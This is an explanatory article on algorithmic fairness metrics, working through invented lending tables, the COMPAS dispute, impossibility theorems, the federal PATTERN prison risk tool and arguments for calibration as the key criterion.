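# How relying on a single fairness metric can hide systemic inequity

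## What fairness metrics measure and what systemic inequity means

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a decision system treats different groups of people. The system might be a bank's credit model, a program that ranks job applicants, or a risk score that a judge consults when deciding whether to jail a defendant. The groups are mostly those that discrimination law protects, such as races, sexes and age groups. Researchers in the United States debated these metrics in the 1960s and 1970s, after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Computer scientists began studying them seriously around 2016, when ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants.

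Each fairness metric compares groups on only one thing, so a good result does not prove that a system is fair, though it is easy to mistake for proof. A group can do as well as others on that measure while doing worse on another, or while still carrying disadvantages that built up long before the system assessed its members. How this happens depends on what each metric counts, so it is best to begin with a single decision.

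### One loan, four possible results

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, breaks most automated decisions down into the same few parts. In a loan decision, for example, the lender has facts about the applicant, such as income, debts and payment history. A model turns these facts into a score, here an estimate of the chance that the applicant will default. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. The lender might refuse anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 30% and approve everyone else.

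The lender wants to know whether the applicant will repay the loan, but nobody knows that when the decision is made. The outcome is recorded later. Lenders use the recorded outcomes of old loans, called "labels" in machine learning, to build and test their models. Decisions about release from jail follow the same steps. The score estimates the chance of rearrest, the judge detains or releases the person, and the recorded outcome is whether the police arrest the person again.

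A lender only learns about repayment from people it lent to. So suppose it tests a new score on 2,000 past borrowers, half from group A and half from group B, to see whom the score would have flagged for refusal. Each borrower falls into one of four cells. The numbers are invented.

| Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and defaulted (true positive, TP) | 120 | 240 |
| Flagged, but repaid (false positive, FP) | 40 | 80 |
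| Not flagged, but defaulted (false negative, FN) | 80 | 160 |
| Not flagged, and repaid (true negative, TN) | 760 | 520 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means the unfavorable result, as in medical testing. Many papers on lending instead call an approval positive, which swaps the names of the error rates.

Everything else comes from dividing one cell, or a sum of cells, by another.

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
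|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share who default) | (TP + FN) / everyone | 20% | 40% |
| Approval rate | (TN + FN) / everyone | 84% | 68% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 5% | 13.3% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | 40% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 75% | 75% |

The false positive rate is the share of good payers whom the lender wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of defaulters whom it does not flag. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who default.

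### Four criteria of fairness

Demographic parity is the simplest criterion. It requires the favourable decision at equal rates:

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B)

where P stands for "the probability of" and the bar reads "given". The moral idea is that something as useful as credit ought to reach both groups equally, whatever their records look like. At 84% against 68%, this lender fails.

Equalized odds brings in what people went on to do. It requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates:

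P(flagged | repaid, A) = P(flagged | repaid, B)

P(not flagged | defaulted, A) = P(not flagged | defaulted, B)

Equalized odds is meant to give people who behave alike the same risk of a wrong judgement, so that neither group bears more than its share of the mistakes. The lender misses 40% of defaulters in each group, which satisfies half of the criterion. But it flags 13.3% of good payers in group B and only 5% in group A, so it fails overall. A popular weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only that people who merit the favourable decision get it at equal rates. Here those people are the good payers, so the lender fails this test too.

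Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values:

P(defaulted | flagged, A) = P(defaulted | flagged, B)

A flag should be equally reliable for both groups. Otherwise, a loan officer would have reason to take it more seriously for one group than for the other. The lender meets this standard exactly, since 75% of flags are correct in each group.

Calibration applies the same thought to the whole scale of scores:

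P(defaulted | score s, A) = P(defaulted | score s, B), for every score s

Borrowers with the same score should have the same risk of default, whatever their group. The table above records only whether each borrower fell above or below the threshold, so it can't show whether a fine-grained score meets this requirement. If the score had only two grades, flagged and not flagged, the lender would fail the requirement, because 9.5% of unflagged borrowers in group A defaulted, compared with 23.5% in group B.

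So the same 2,000 decisions are fair by predictive parity and unfair by demographic parity and equalized odds. Better engineering generally won't remove the conflict, because an imperfect score can't satisfy all three criteria at once when base rates differ between groups (see the next section).

All four criteria compare groups. Individual metrics instead test whether similar people get similar results, or whether a decision would change if only the applicant's sex or race were different. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) note in *I think this is fair* that experts use individual metrics less in high-stakes settings, partly because there is no generally accepted way to measure how similar two people are.

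### Differences, ratios and the four-fifths rule

To combine two rates into a single figure, an analyst subtracts one from the other or divides one by the other, then chooses a threshold for passing. Luo and colleagues describe two customary thresholds: a ratio of approval rates of at least 80%, or a gap between groups of no more than 10 percentage points.

The same decisions can pass or fail depending on whether the analyst subtracts the two groups' rates or divides them. The lender's false positive rates are 8.3 points apart, which is inside the 10-point line, but they fail as a ratio because a good payer in group B is 2.7 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group A. Approval rates narrowly pass as a ratio (68 / 84, or 0.81) but clearly fail as a difference (16 points). If the analyst counts refusals instead of approvals, the same decisions give rates of 32% for group B and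 16% for group A, so group B's rate is double.

The contrast between the difference and the ratio is greater when rates are low. If a firm hires 2% of its male applicants and 1% of its female applicants, the difference is one percentage point, which sounds negligible even though women are hired at half the rate of men. The difference better shows how many people a gap affects, the ratio better shows how unequal their chances are, and reporting both takes very little effort. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of 341 publications, cites one researcher's advice to avoid ratios because they are harder to interpret, but that advice seems too strong.

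Some metrics lose further detail by averaging. The "average odds difference" is the mean of the gap in false positive rates and the gap in true positive rates (the share of defaulters whom the lender catches, or 1 − FNR). For the invented lender, those gaps are 8.3 points and zero, so the average is 4.2 points, half the gap that good payers in group B face. The survey's formula also keeps the plus and minus signs, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. A system that wrongly flagged 10 points more of group B's good payers and caught 10 points fewer of its defaulters would get a perfect score of zero, even though both error rates were higher for group B. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, reviewed 95 studies and found average odds and related metrics in 26 of them, more than any other kind.

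The 80% line comes from the four-fifths rule in American employment law. The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission adopted in 1978, as NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* recounts. To apply the rule, an official divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, which gives the impact ratio. If an employer hires half of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the women's impact ratio is 0.7. The agencies generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

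A ratio below 0.8 is only evidence of adverse impact. An employer can still defend its test as job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the Guidelines explain how to show this. Smaller gaps can also count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, so an employer with a ratio of 0.81 could still fall short. A data scientist who borrows only the 0.8 threshold takes the easiest part of the procedure and leaves out the checks for significance and business necessity.

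The rule's legal basis is weakening. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The dispute concerns disparate impact, the doctrine that a rule that is neutral on its face can be unlawful if it harms a protected group without justification. The Office of Personnel Management, which writes the federal government's own hiring rules, removed its references to the Guidelines, effective July 31. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its part of the Guidelines, to take effect in January 2027. Former leaders of the equal-employment agencies dispute the legal opinion. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarises their argument that Supreme Court decisions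 over many years let the government enforce the disparate-impact provisions as written. Machine-learning researchers use the 80% line as their own convention and can keep using it even if the Guidelines are rescinded.

### Systemic inequity

Group B's base rate in the invented table is twice group A's. None of the rates explains why.

Systemic inequity is lasting group disadvantage that many institutions and decisions produce together. It differs from the more familiar bias of a single decision-maker or model. A loan officer is biased if they turn down an applicant from group B but approve one from group A with the same file. A model is biased if it errs more often, or in a more harmful direction, for one group, perhaps because its training data included few examples of that group. The bank can trace either fault to its source and retrain the officer or rebuild the model.

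Systemic inequity can arise from many decisions, made by different institutions over time. If employers have paid members of group B less for the same work, and banks refused their parents mortgages, fewer of them will have savings or a house to fall back on. One broken-down car can then lead to a missed payment, so group B defaults more often, even if today's loan officer is scrupulous and today's model is accurate. A gap in base rates doesn't prove this history by itself, because one group may be younger and have shorter credit histories. Researchers also use a narrower term, systemic discrimination, for discrimination in other decisions that indirectly affects the present one, which a later section discusses.

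Most of the criteria would miss the inequity here even if the lender's predictions were perfect. Baumann points out that an ideal predictor would be right about everyone, though no real one is. With such a predictor, the lender has false positive and false negative rates of zero in both groups, everyone it flags would have defaulted, and it meets equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration perfectly. It also approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, and whatever made group B poorer is unchanged. Only demographic parity shows a disparity, with an impact ratio of 0.75. But a bigoted loan officer who produced the same approval rates would have the same ratio, so the ratio doesn't show which problem is present.

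One of the real cases Baumann lists is the Austrian public employment service, which scored job seekers on their prospects of finding work. Women, older people and disabled people got systematically lower scores, which gave them less access to support programmes. The scores might well have been accurate. If employers are reluctant to hire disabled people, low forecasts for disabled job seekers are correct and would do well on a calibration check. But people who already face a harder labour market still get less help finding work.

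Research on fairness in software mostly studies sources of bias other than systemic inequity. Nepomuceno and Petrillo sorted 95 studies by the source of the bias and put 64 under the model, 34 under the data and 13 under the people who design and use the software, with some studies in more than one class. Their classification includes history only as a defect in a dataset. Of the 95 studies, 75 try to find bias and only 21 try to explain it.

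### How common it is to rely on one metric

Luo and colleagues write that nearly half of existing studies on mitigating unfairness rely on a single metric. The figure comes from the survey of 341 publications on methods for reducing bias in classifiers, 324 of which report experiments. In that survey, 45% of publications used only one fairness metric and the average was two, although the same literature contained 109 different metrics. The most common was the difference in favourable decisions between groups, which 136 publications used, followed by equal opportunity with about 90 and the ratio of favourable decisions with 60.

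The "nearly half" figure is sound for research papers up to about 2022 that propose or test a repair, but it does not estimate how many banks or courts check their systems with a single metric. These papers use the metric to compare methods, often on the same few datasets (half of the experimental papers used COMPAS data).

There is less evidence from working developers, but it suggests a worse problem. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners with projects in 23 countries. Only three had used explicit fairness metrics. Twelve described little or no evaluation of fairness, and eleven had relied instead on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy. One of the eleven said that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". The invented lender would pass that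 test because its score is correct for 82% of the 2,000 borrowers, but this overall figure hides the difference between group A, where it is correct for 88%, and group B, where it is correct for 76%.

The researchers recruited only 26 people, through personal contacts and LinkedIn, so the sample can't represent a whole industry. But their recruitment messages left out the word "fairness" to avoid attracting people who already cared about it, which makes the result harder to dismiss. Sixteen of the 26 said that fairness played no part when they traded off performance, usability and deadlines. One of the three who did measure fairness used several metrics, including demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration. In this small sample, the typical problem was having no fairness metric at all.

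Convenience plays a large part in which fairness metrics experts choose. Luo and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that experts favour metrics that are popular and easy to implement, take them from their organisation's standard set, or reuse the ones from the last evaluation. Experts often then apply the same metrics to sex, race and age, across different settings. For their own study, Luo and colleagues asked 26 people with no AI expertise to judge the fairness of a credit-rating model. The participants chose which characteristics to check, matched metrics to them and set their own limits on acceptable unfairness, which were generally stricter than the customary ones. They tended to fit the metric to the context, and some preferred to design their own.

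## Why one risk score can be fair by one metric and unfair by another

The hypothetical lender's 2,000 decisions met predictive parity but failed equalized odds. In 2016, a company and a team of journalists argued publicly about a real risk score that showed much the same pattern. Both sides had calculated correctly, but they had divided the same errors by different totals. Researchers soon proved that the two results could hardly have agreed for a score like this one.

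### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe, a private company, made COMPAS. In Broward County, Florida, most people who enter the jail answer a COMPAS questionnaire, and the software turns their answers into a score from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county uses the score mainly to decide whether to hold someone until trial.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the pretrial cases, and searched criminal records for new arrests. It counted a defendant as having reoffended if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, though an arrest is only a stand-in for a crime. It treated any score of 5 or more as a flag because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores.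 The counts for Black and white defendants fill the same four cells as the lender's.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and reoffended (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, but did not reoffend (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, but reoffended (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, and did not reoffend (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
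| False negative rate (FNR) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk. Its errors therefore hurt Black defendants more often than white defendants, who more often benefited from them. ProPublica based its charge of bias on this difference.

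Northpointe replied that ProPublica had picked the wrong criterion. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) recounts that the company argued for predictive parity and showed that COMPAS satisfied it. ProPublica's own tables supported this, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. If anything, a flag was slightly more reliable for Black defendants.

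Both results come from the same 805 Black and 349 white defendants who were wrongly flagged. ProPublica divided these counts by the number of defendants who did not reoffend (1,795 Black and 1,488 white) and got 45% and 23%. Northpointe's criterion divides them by the number of defendants who were flagged (2,174 and 854), which gives 37% and 41%. A defendant who knows he won't reoffend has good reason to care about ProPublica's figure, while a judge who sees a flag but doesn't know what the defendant will do has good reason to care about Northpointe's.

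Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica, preferred calibration, and COMPAS did well by that measure too. Chouldechova found that each of the ten scores corresponded to approximately the same risk for Black and white defendants. Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity, because two groups can have the same risk at every score and still have different PPVs if a larger share of one group's flagged members have 9s and 10s. The calibration also holds only for race. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so a judge who read the score the same way for both sexes would have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

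When ProPublica counted only COMPAS scores above 7 as a flag, as some critics thought it should, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be flagged, a larger ratio than at its original, lower threshold. Chouldechova tried every possible threshold and found unequal error rates across the whole range.

### Deriving the conflict

Chouldechova explained the pattern with one equation, which follows from the definitions in the lender's table. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Then pN people have the outcome and (1 − p)N do not. The score catches a share 1 − FNR of the people who have it, so the number of correct flags is

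TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

Since a share PPV of the flags are correct and the rest are wrong, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong flags for every correct one:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate divides the wrong flags by everyone without the outcome:

FPR = FP / [(1 − p)N]

Put the first two lines into the third, and N cancels out:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The equation holds for any set of yes-or-no predictions with at least some correct flags, whether they come from software, a judge or a coin flip. The first factor, p / (1 − p), is the base rate expressed as odds, so it rises with the base rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the second and third factors are the same for both, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate.

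The invented lender is an example of this. Its PPV was 75% and its FNR 40% in both groups, so the equation gives a false positive rate of 0.25 × 0.333 × 0.6 = 5% for group A and 0.667 × 0.333 × 0.6 = 13.3% for group B. Good payers in group B were 2.7 times as likely to be wrongly flagged only because group B's odds of default were 2.7 times as high.

The lender could lower group B's false positive rate to 5% while keeping its flags 75% reliable. But then it could flag only 120 people in group B, 90 of them defaulters, and it would miss the other 310 defaulters. The unfairness would shift to the false negative rate, which would be 77.5% in group B and 40% in group A.

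A score could satisfy all the metrics at once if it flagged only people who went on to reoffend and missed the same share of reoffenders in each group. The middle factor would then be zero, and so would the false positive rate, whatever the base rates. This exception is of little practical use; nearly four in ten of COMPAS's flags were wrong.

With base rates of 51.4% for Black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants, COMPAS could not have had equal PPVs, false positive rates and false negative rates for both groups. Chouldechova calls the gap in error rates a direct consequence of predictive parity and unequal base rates. These conditions do explain why there is a gap, but they don't determine its size. If Black defendants had the same PPV and FNR as white defendants, their higher base rate would give them a false positive rate of 38.3%, compared with 23.5% for white defendants. Their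 actual rate was 44.9%. On this calculation, base rates account for about 15 points of the 21-point gap. The rest arises because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, an effect partly offset by its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants.

Chouldechova also calculated how the gap affects people if a flag brings a harsher penalty. Suppose everyone with a flag gets one fixed penalty and everyone else gets a lighter one. Among people who would not have reoffended, the groups' average penalties then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. As a hypothetical example, if a flag in Broward County meant 30 extra days in jail, Black defendants who did not reoffend would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants who did not reoffend. The calculation would look very different if a flag brought help, such as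 a place on a treatment programme, because a false positive would then be someone who got help without needing it.

### The same conflict without a threshold

One might hope to escape by dropping the flag and giving the judge the whole score. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved, at about the same time as Chouldechova, that this doesn't work either. Their theorem concerns three requirements:

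- The score is calibrated within each group, in the strict sense that 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the outcome.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

A risk score can be judged by three fairness conditions. Calibration within groups requires that, in each group, the share of people who have the predicted outcome match the probability their score gives. Balance for the positive class requires that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group, and balance for the negative class requires the same for people who don't. The two balance conditions are equalized odds adapted to scores. No score can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

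The reason takes only a few lines. If a score is calibrated in the strict sense, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Call the average score y for people with the outcome and x for people without it. The group's average is a weighted mix of these two:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

which rearranges to

x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

If both groups have the same x and the same y but different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0. This is perfect prediction, where everyone with the outcome has a score of 100% and everyone else has a score of zero. If the base rates are equal, both groups have the same equation, so there is no conflict.

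Suppose the lender's defaulters averaged a score of 50% in both groups. With base rates of 20% and 40%, calibration would then force borrowers who repaid to average 12.5% in group A and 33.3% in group B. These averages are calculated without a threshold, so the lender can't fix the gap by moving one. The conflict would shrink if the lender predicted defaults more accurately or if the groups' default rates came closer together.

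### PATTERN, a score that fails more than it has to

Some gaps in error rates are avoidable, though these theorems can make them all look inevitable. The risk score that the US government uses in federal prisons illustrates this.

The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to build a risk assessment for federal prisons and to test it every year, including for racial and ethnic neutrality. The result, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), consists of four points-based tools, with one for general reoffending and one for violence for each sex. General reoffending means any new arrest (except for most traffic offences) or return to federal custody within three years of release. On the men's general scale, a man gets 35 points for being under 26 and up to 40 for his criminal history, and he can lose up to 12 by completing programmes. Each tool sorts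 people into minimum, low, medium or high risk, and those rated medium or high count as flagged.

The flag affects how long people stay in prison. For every 30 qualifying days, eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards supervised release or a move to a halfway house or home confinement. Those whom both tools rate minimum or low risk, and whose risk has not risen over two assessments, earn 15 days, which adds up to about two more months of credit over a year. According to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, prisoners at medium or high risk must also petition the warden before the Bureau of Prisons will apply their credits.

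The most recent full test of PATTERN is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), which covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in fiscal 2019. They left before the tool came into use, so the analysts used old records to work out what each person would have scored. So nobody in the sample lost any credits, and the tool could not have influenced the results.

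Its main result is an AUC between .745 and .776, depending on the tool and the length of follow-up. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so .5 is no better than guessing. The National Institute of Justice counts an AUC of .714 or higher as strong. The men's general tool meets that threshold for every racial group, with AUCs ranging from .734 for Native American men to .860 for Asian men.

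AUC within a group depends only on the order in which the tool ranks its members. If PATTERN added 20 points to every Black man's score, the AUC for Black men would not change, though thousands more of them would cross the threshold. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS had nearly identical ranking accuracy for Black and white defendants (62.3% and 62.5%) but very different error rates.

The rates below are for men on the general tool. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged people who did not reoffend.

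| | White | Black | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | .432 | .500 | .724 |
| PPV | .72 | .66 | .83 |
| NPV | .74 | .72 | .47 |
| FPR | .19 | .41 | .41 |
| FNR | .37 | .23 | .25 |

A Black man who went on to stay out of trouble was more than twice as likely to have a flag as a white man who did the same. That resembles COMPAS, and it's tempting to give the same explanation. Chouldechova's equation shows how far the explanation goes. With the report's raw counts, to avoid rounding errors, it gives

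White: 0.760 × 0.396 × 0.630 = 0.190

Black: 1.001 × 0.524 × 0.775 = 0.406

Both match the published rates. Now put the Black base rate into the white row and leave the rest alone:

1.001 × 0.396 × 0.630 = 0.250

If the tool had been as reliable for Black men as for white men, and had missed the same share of reoffenders, the false positive rate would have risen from 19% to 25%, well below the actual 41%. The tool would have wrongly flagged about 1,840 of the Black men in the sample instead of 2,994.

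The split depends on which group's row one starts with. Putting the white base rate into the Black row lowers 41% to 31%, so the base rates account for between 6 and 10 points of a 22-point gap. Either way, more than half of the gap comes from differences in how the tool performs. It missed fewer Black reoffenders, and its flags were wrong more often for Black men. Unlike COMPAS, PATTERN fails predictive parity as well as equalized odds.

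The same problem shows up when we look at each risk category instead of the flag. These are the shares of men who reoffended, calculated from the counts in the report.

| Category | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12% | 7% | 7% | 3% | 12% |
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 20% | 56% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 53% | 78% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 80% | 87% |

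Some of these cells are small (only 34 Native American men were in the minimum category), but the comparison between Black and white men is based on large numbers. Black men reoffended less often than white men in every category. In Broward County, by contrast, Black defendants reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants in every COMPAS category.

A category spans many scores, so the National Institute of Justice also compared people with the same score. Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, Hispanic men 4.3 points and Asian men 9.3 points. The general tool for women also overpredicted reoffending, by 7.9 points for Black women and 4.4 points for Hispanic women. The estimate for Asian women was 9.9 points, but it was based on only 96 women and narrowly missed statistical significance. The overprediction for Black men and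 Black women had grown since the previous year's test. The error was in the opposite direction for Native Americans, with Native American men 12.5 points more likely to reoffend than white men with the same score.

The reason is still unclear. PATTERN gives everyone the same points for the same record, so it will overestimate risk for any group whose members reoffend less than other people with the same record. The report suggests bias in criminal-history data and changes in arrest rates over time as possible explanations, but it adds that the time trend can't fully explain the result for Black women.

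The comparison between Black and Native American men is odder.

Black and Native American men both have a false positive rate of 41%, and their false negative rates are 23% and 25%. An auditor who compared the two groups by equalized odds alone would find PATTERN almost equally accurate for both. Yet 83% of the Native American men it flagged reoffended, compared with 66% of the Black men it flagged. Among Native American men placed in the lower-risk group, only 47% did not reoffend. Most of this low negative predictive value follows from their base rate of 72%, since it would still have been only about 50% if their error rates had matched those of Black men. COMPAS showed the reverse conflict, with similar predictive values but unequal error rates.

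Native American men rated low risk reoffended at almost the same rate (56%) as Black men rated medium risk (55%). Under the credit rules, only the Native American men could earn the extra five days, and only if the violence tool also rated them minimum or low.

Which group the violence tool appears to treat worse depends on the metric. The tool flagged 47% of Black men who did not reoffend violently and 29% of white men who did not, which looks like bias against Black men. But Black men were 4.9 points more likely to commit a violent reoffence than white men with the same score, so by calibration the tool was lenient towards them. The base rates are 25% for Black men and 13% for white men. Putting the Black base rate into the white row gives a false positive rate of 64%, above the actual 47%, so the gap in false positive rates is smaller than the base rates alone would have produced.

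Citing Chouldechova, the National Institute of Justice notes that no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness when base rates differ. That is a reasonable response to demands for equal error rates, and people disagree about whether gaps in error rates show unfairness at all. But it doesn't justify the overprediction. The report gives priority to whether equal scores mean equal risk. On the general tools they don't, and the report calls this disparity its leading concern. No theorem prevents a tool from making equal scores mean equal risk. If necessary, the designers could use separate scales for each group, as PATTERN already does for men and women, though doing this by race would mean the government treated prisoners differently because of their race.

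*Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025) also found that the assessment predicted accurately in all five racial and ethnic groups but overestimated risk for some and underestimated it for others. The paper adds less independent support than it might seem to, because Labrecque and Hester were also the consultants for the government's report.

Little has changed since. The Justice Department had already moved the thresholds in 2022, which reduced the racial impact but left the overprediction in place. In January 2026, GAO reported that the 2022 version of PATTERN and the August 2024 test were still the most recent. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' official list, *AG Reports on FSA*, includes no later test. In September, the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office to oversee time credits, but the announcement does not mention the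 risk tool.

PATTERN is in daily use. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under the First Step Act, 2025* (2026) reports that the tool rated 59% of Black prisoners and 35% of white prisoners as medium or high risk at the end of 2024. Justice Department officials told GAO that they had not found an ideal solution. Their researchers were looking into whether they could train the tool on new convictions instead of new arrests, but did not yet know whether they could get the data.

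## The case for relying on one criterion

The impossibility theorems create a dilemma only if fairness requires every criterion in them. Some researchers deny that it does. They think a lender or court should hold people with the same risk to the same standard, and that a gap in error rates or approval rates is at most a reason to look further. If they're right, an auditor who chose the right criterion might not need any others.

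### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, start from the costs and benefits of each decision. Suppose a repaid loan earns a lender $3,000 and a default costs it $7,000. Lending to someone whose chance of default is p then earns, on average,

(1 − p) × 3,000 − p × 7,000

dollars, which is positive only if p is below 30%. So the lender should approve everyone below 30% and refuse everyone above it. Nothing in the calculation depends on the applicant's group. The same reasoning applies to jail: if preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, a judge should detain people who have at least a 50% chance of committing one.

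This rule has an obvious claim to fairness because everyone faces the same standard, but it usually produces unequal error rates. To see why, suppose the lender knows each applicant's true chance of default, and there are only three levels of risk. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Chance of default | Decision | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Approve | 700 | 400 |
| 40% | Refuse | 200 | 300 |
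| 70% | Refuse | 100 | 300 |

The lender refuses 300 people in group C, of whom 150 would have repaid (60% of the 200 and 30% of the 100). It approves another 630 good payers in that group, so the false positive rate is 150 out of 780, or 19%. In group D the lender refuses 270 of the 630 good payers, or 43%. The false negative rates are 32% for group C and 11% for group D, the positive predictive values are 50% and 55%, and the approval rates are 70% and 40%. The lender fails demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, even though it applied one rule and was right about everybody's risk.

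These rates are averages over people at very different distances from the threshold. Whether the lender holds both groups to one standard depends on how it treats applicants just above and just below the 30% threshold. But the false positive rate also counts good payers at 10% and 70%, who are far from the threshold, and the two groups have different numbers of them. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

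Equalizing the false positive rates would mean giving up the single standard. To lower group D's rate to 19% at the least cost, the lender would have to approve about 248 of the 300 people in group D with a 40% risk, while still refusing all 200 people in group C with the same risk.

A longer version of the paper, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), works through a medical example. The team estimated diabetes risk for about 15,000 American adults from their age, weight for height and race. About 11% of Asian Americans had diabetes, compared with 9% of white Americans. If doctors screened everyone whose risk was at least 1.5%, as earlier researchers had suggested, they would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. The false positive rates, meaning the shares of people without diabetes who would take a blood test, would be 79% and 67%.

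Doctors could screen 75% of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans. But both groups would be worse off, because some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would miss a useful test and some white Americans would take one that isn't worth the trouble. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, the best decision rule violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates.

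The argument is convincing if two assumptions hold. The first is that the risk estimates are accurate for each group. When the team left race out of the diabetes model, a nominal threshold of 1.5% was in effect a threshold of 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. The second is that a mistake harms everyone about equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a court might have grounds for separate thresholds if detention does more damage to Black defendants than to white ones.

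In practice, an auditor who sees only decisions and outcomes can't directly check whether the decisions followed the single-threshold rule, because nobody records a person's true risk. The nearest thing the auditor can measure is calibration.

### Coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) considers eleven criteria and argues that only calibration could be a necessary condition of fairness. Hedden finds a prediction procedure that is plainly fair and checks which criteria it violates.

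Suppose everyone in a population gets a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the labelled chance as the score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other algorithm could be expected to do better.

In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, so 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

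| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria, yet nobody has suffered unfairness because of their room. The violations arise because Room B has more coins near 0.5, which are harder to predict. The algorithm satisfies the remaining criterion, calibration, because a coin labelled 0.75 has the same chance of landing heads in either room. Since the base rates are equal, the example goes further than the impossibility theorems, which apply only when base rates differ.

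Hedden also argues in favor of calibration. If the same score meant a different chance of reoffending for each group, it would be different evidence depending on the person's group. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that a decision-maker who knew people's groups would then have an incentive to treat people with equal scores differently.

However, calibration can require an algorithm to use group membership. Hedden imagines that the coins are unlabeled, and that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance. The only calibrated scores are 0.1 for everyone in room A and 0.3 for everyone in room B. Hedden would rather give up blindness to group membership than calibration.

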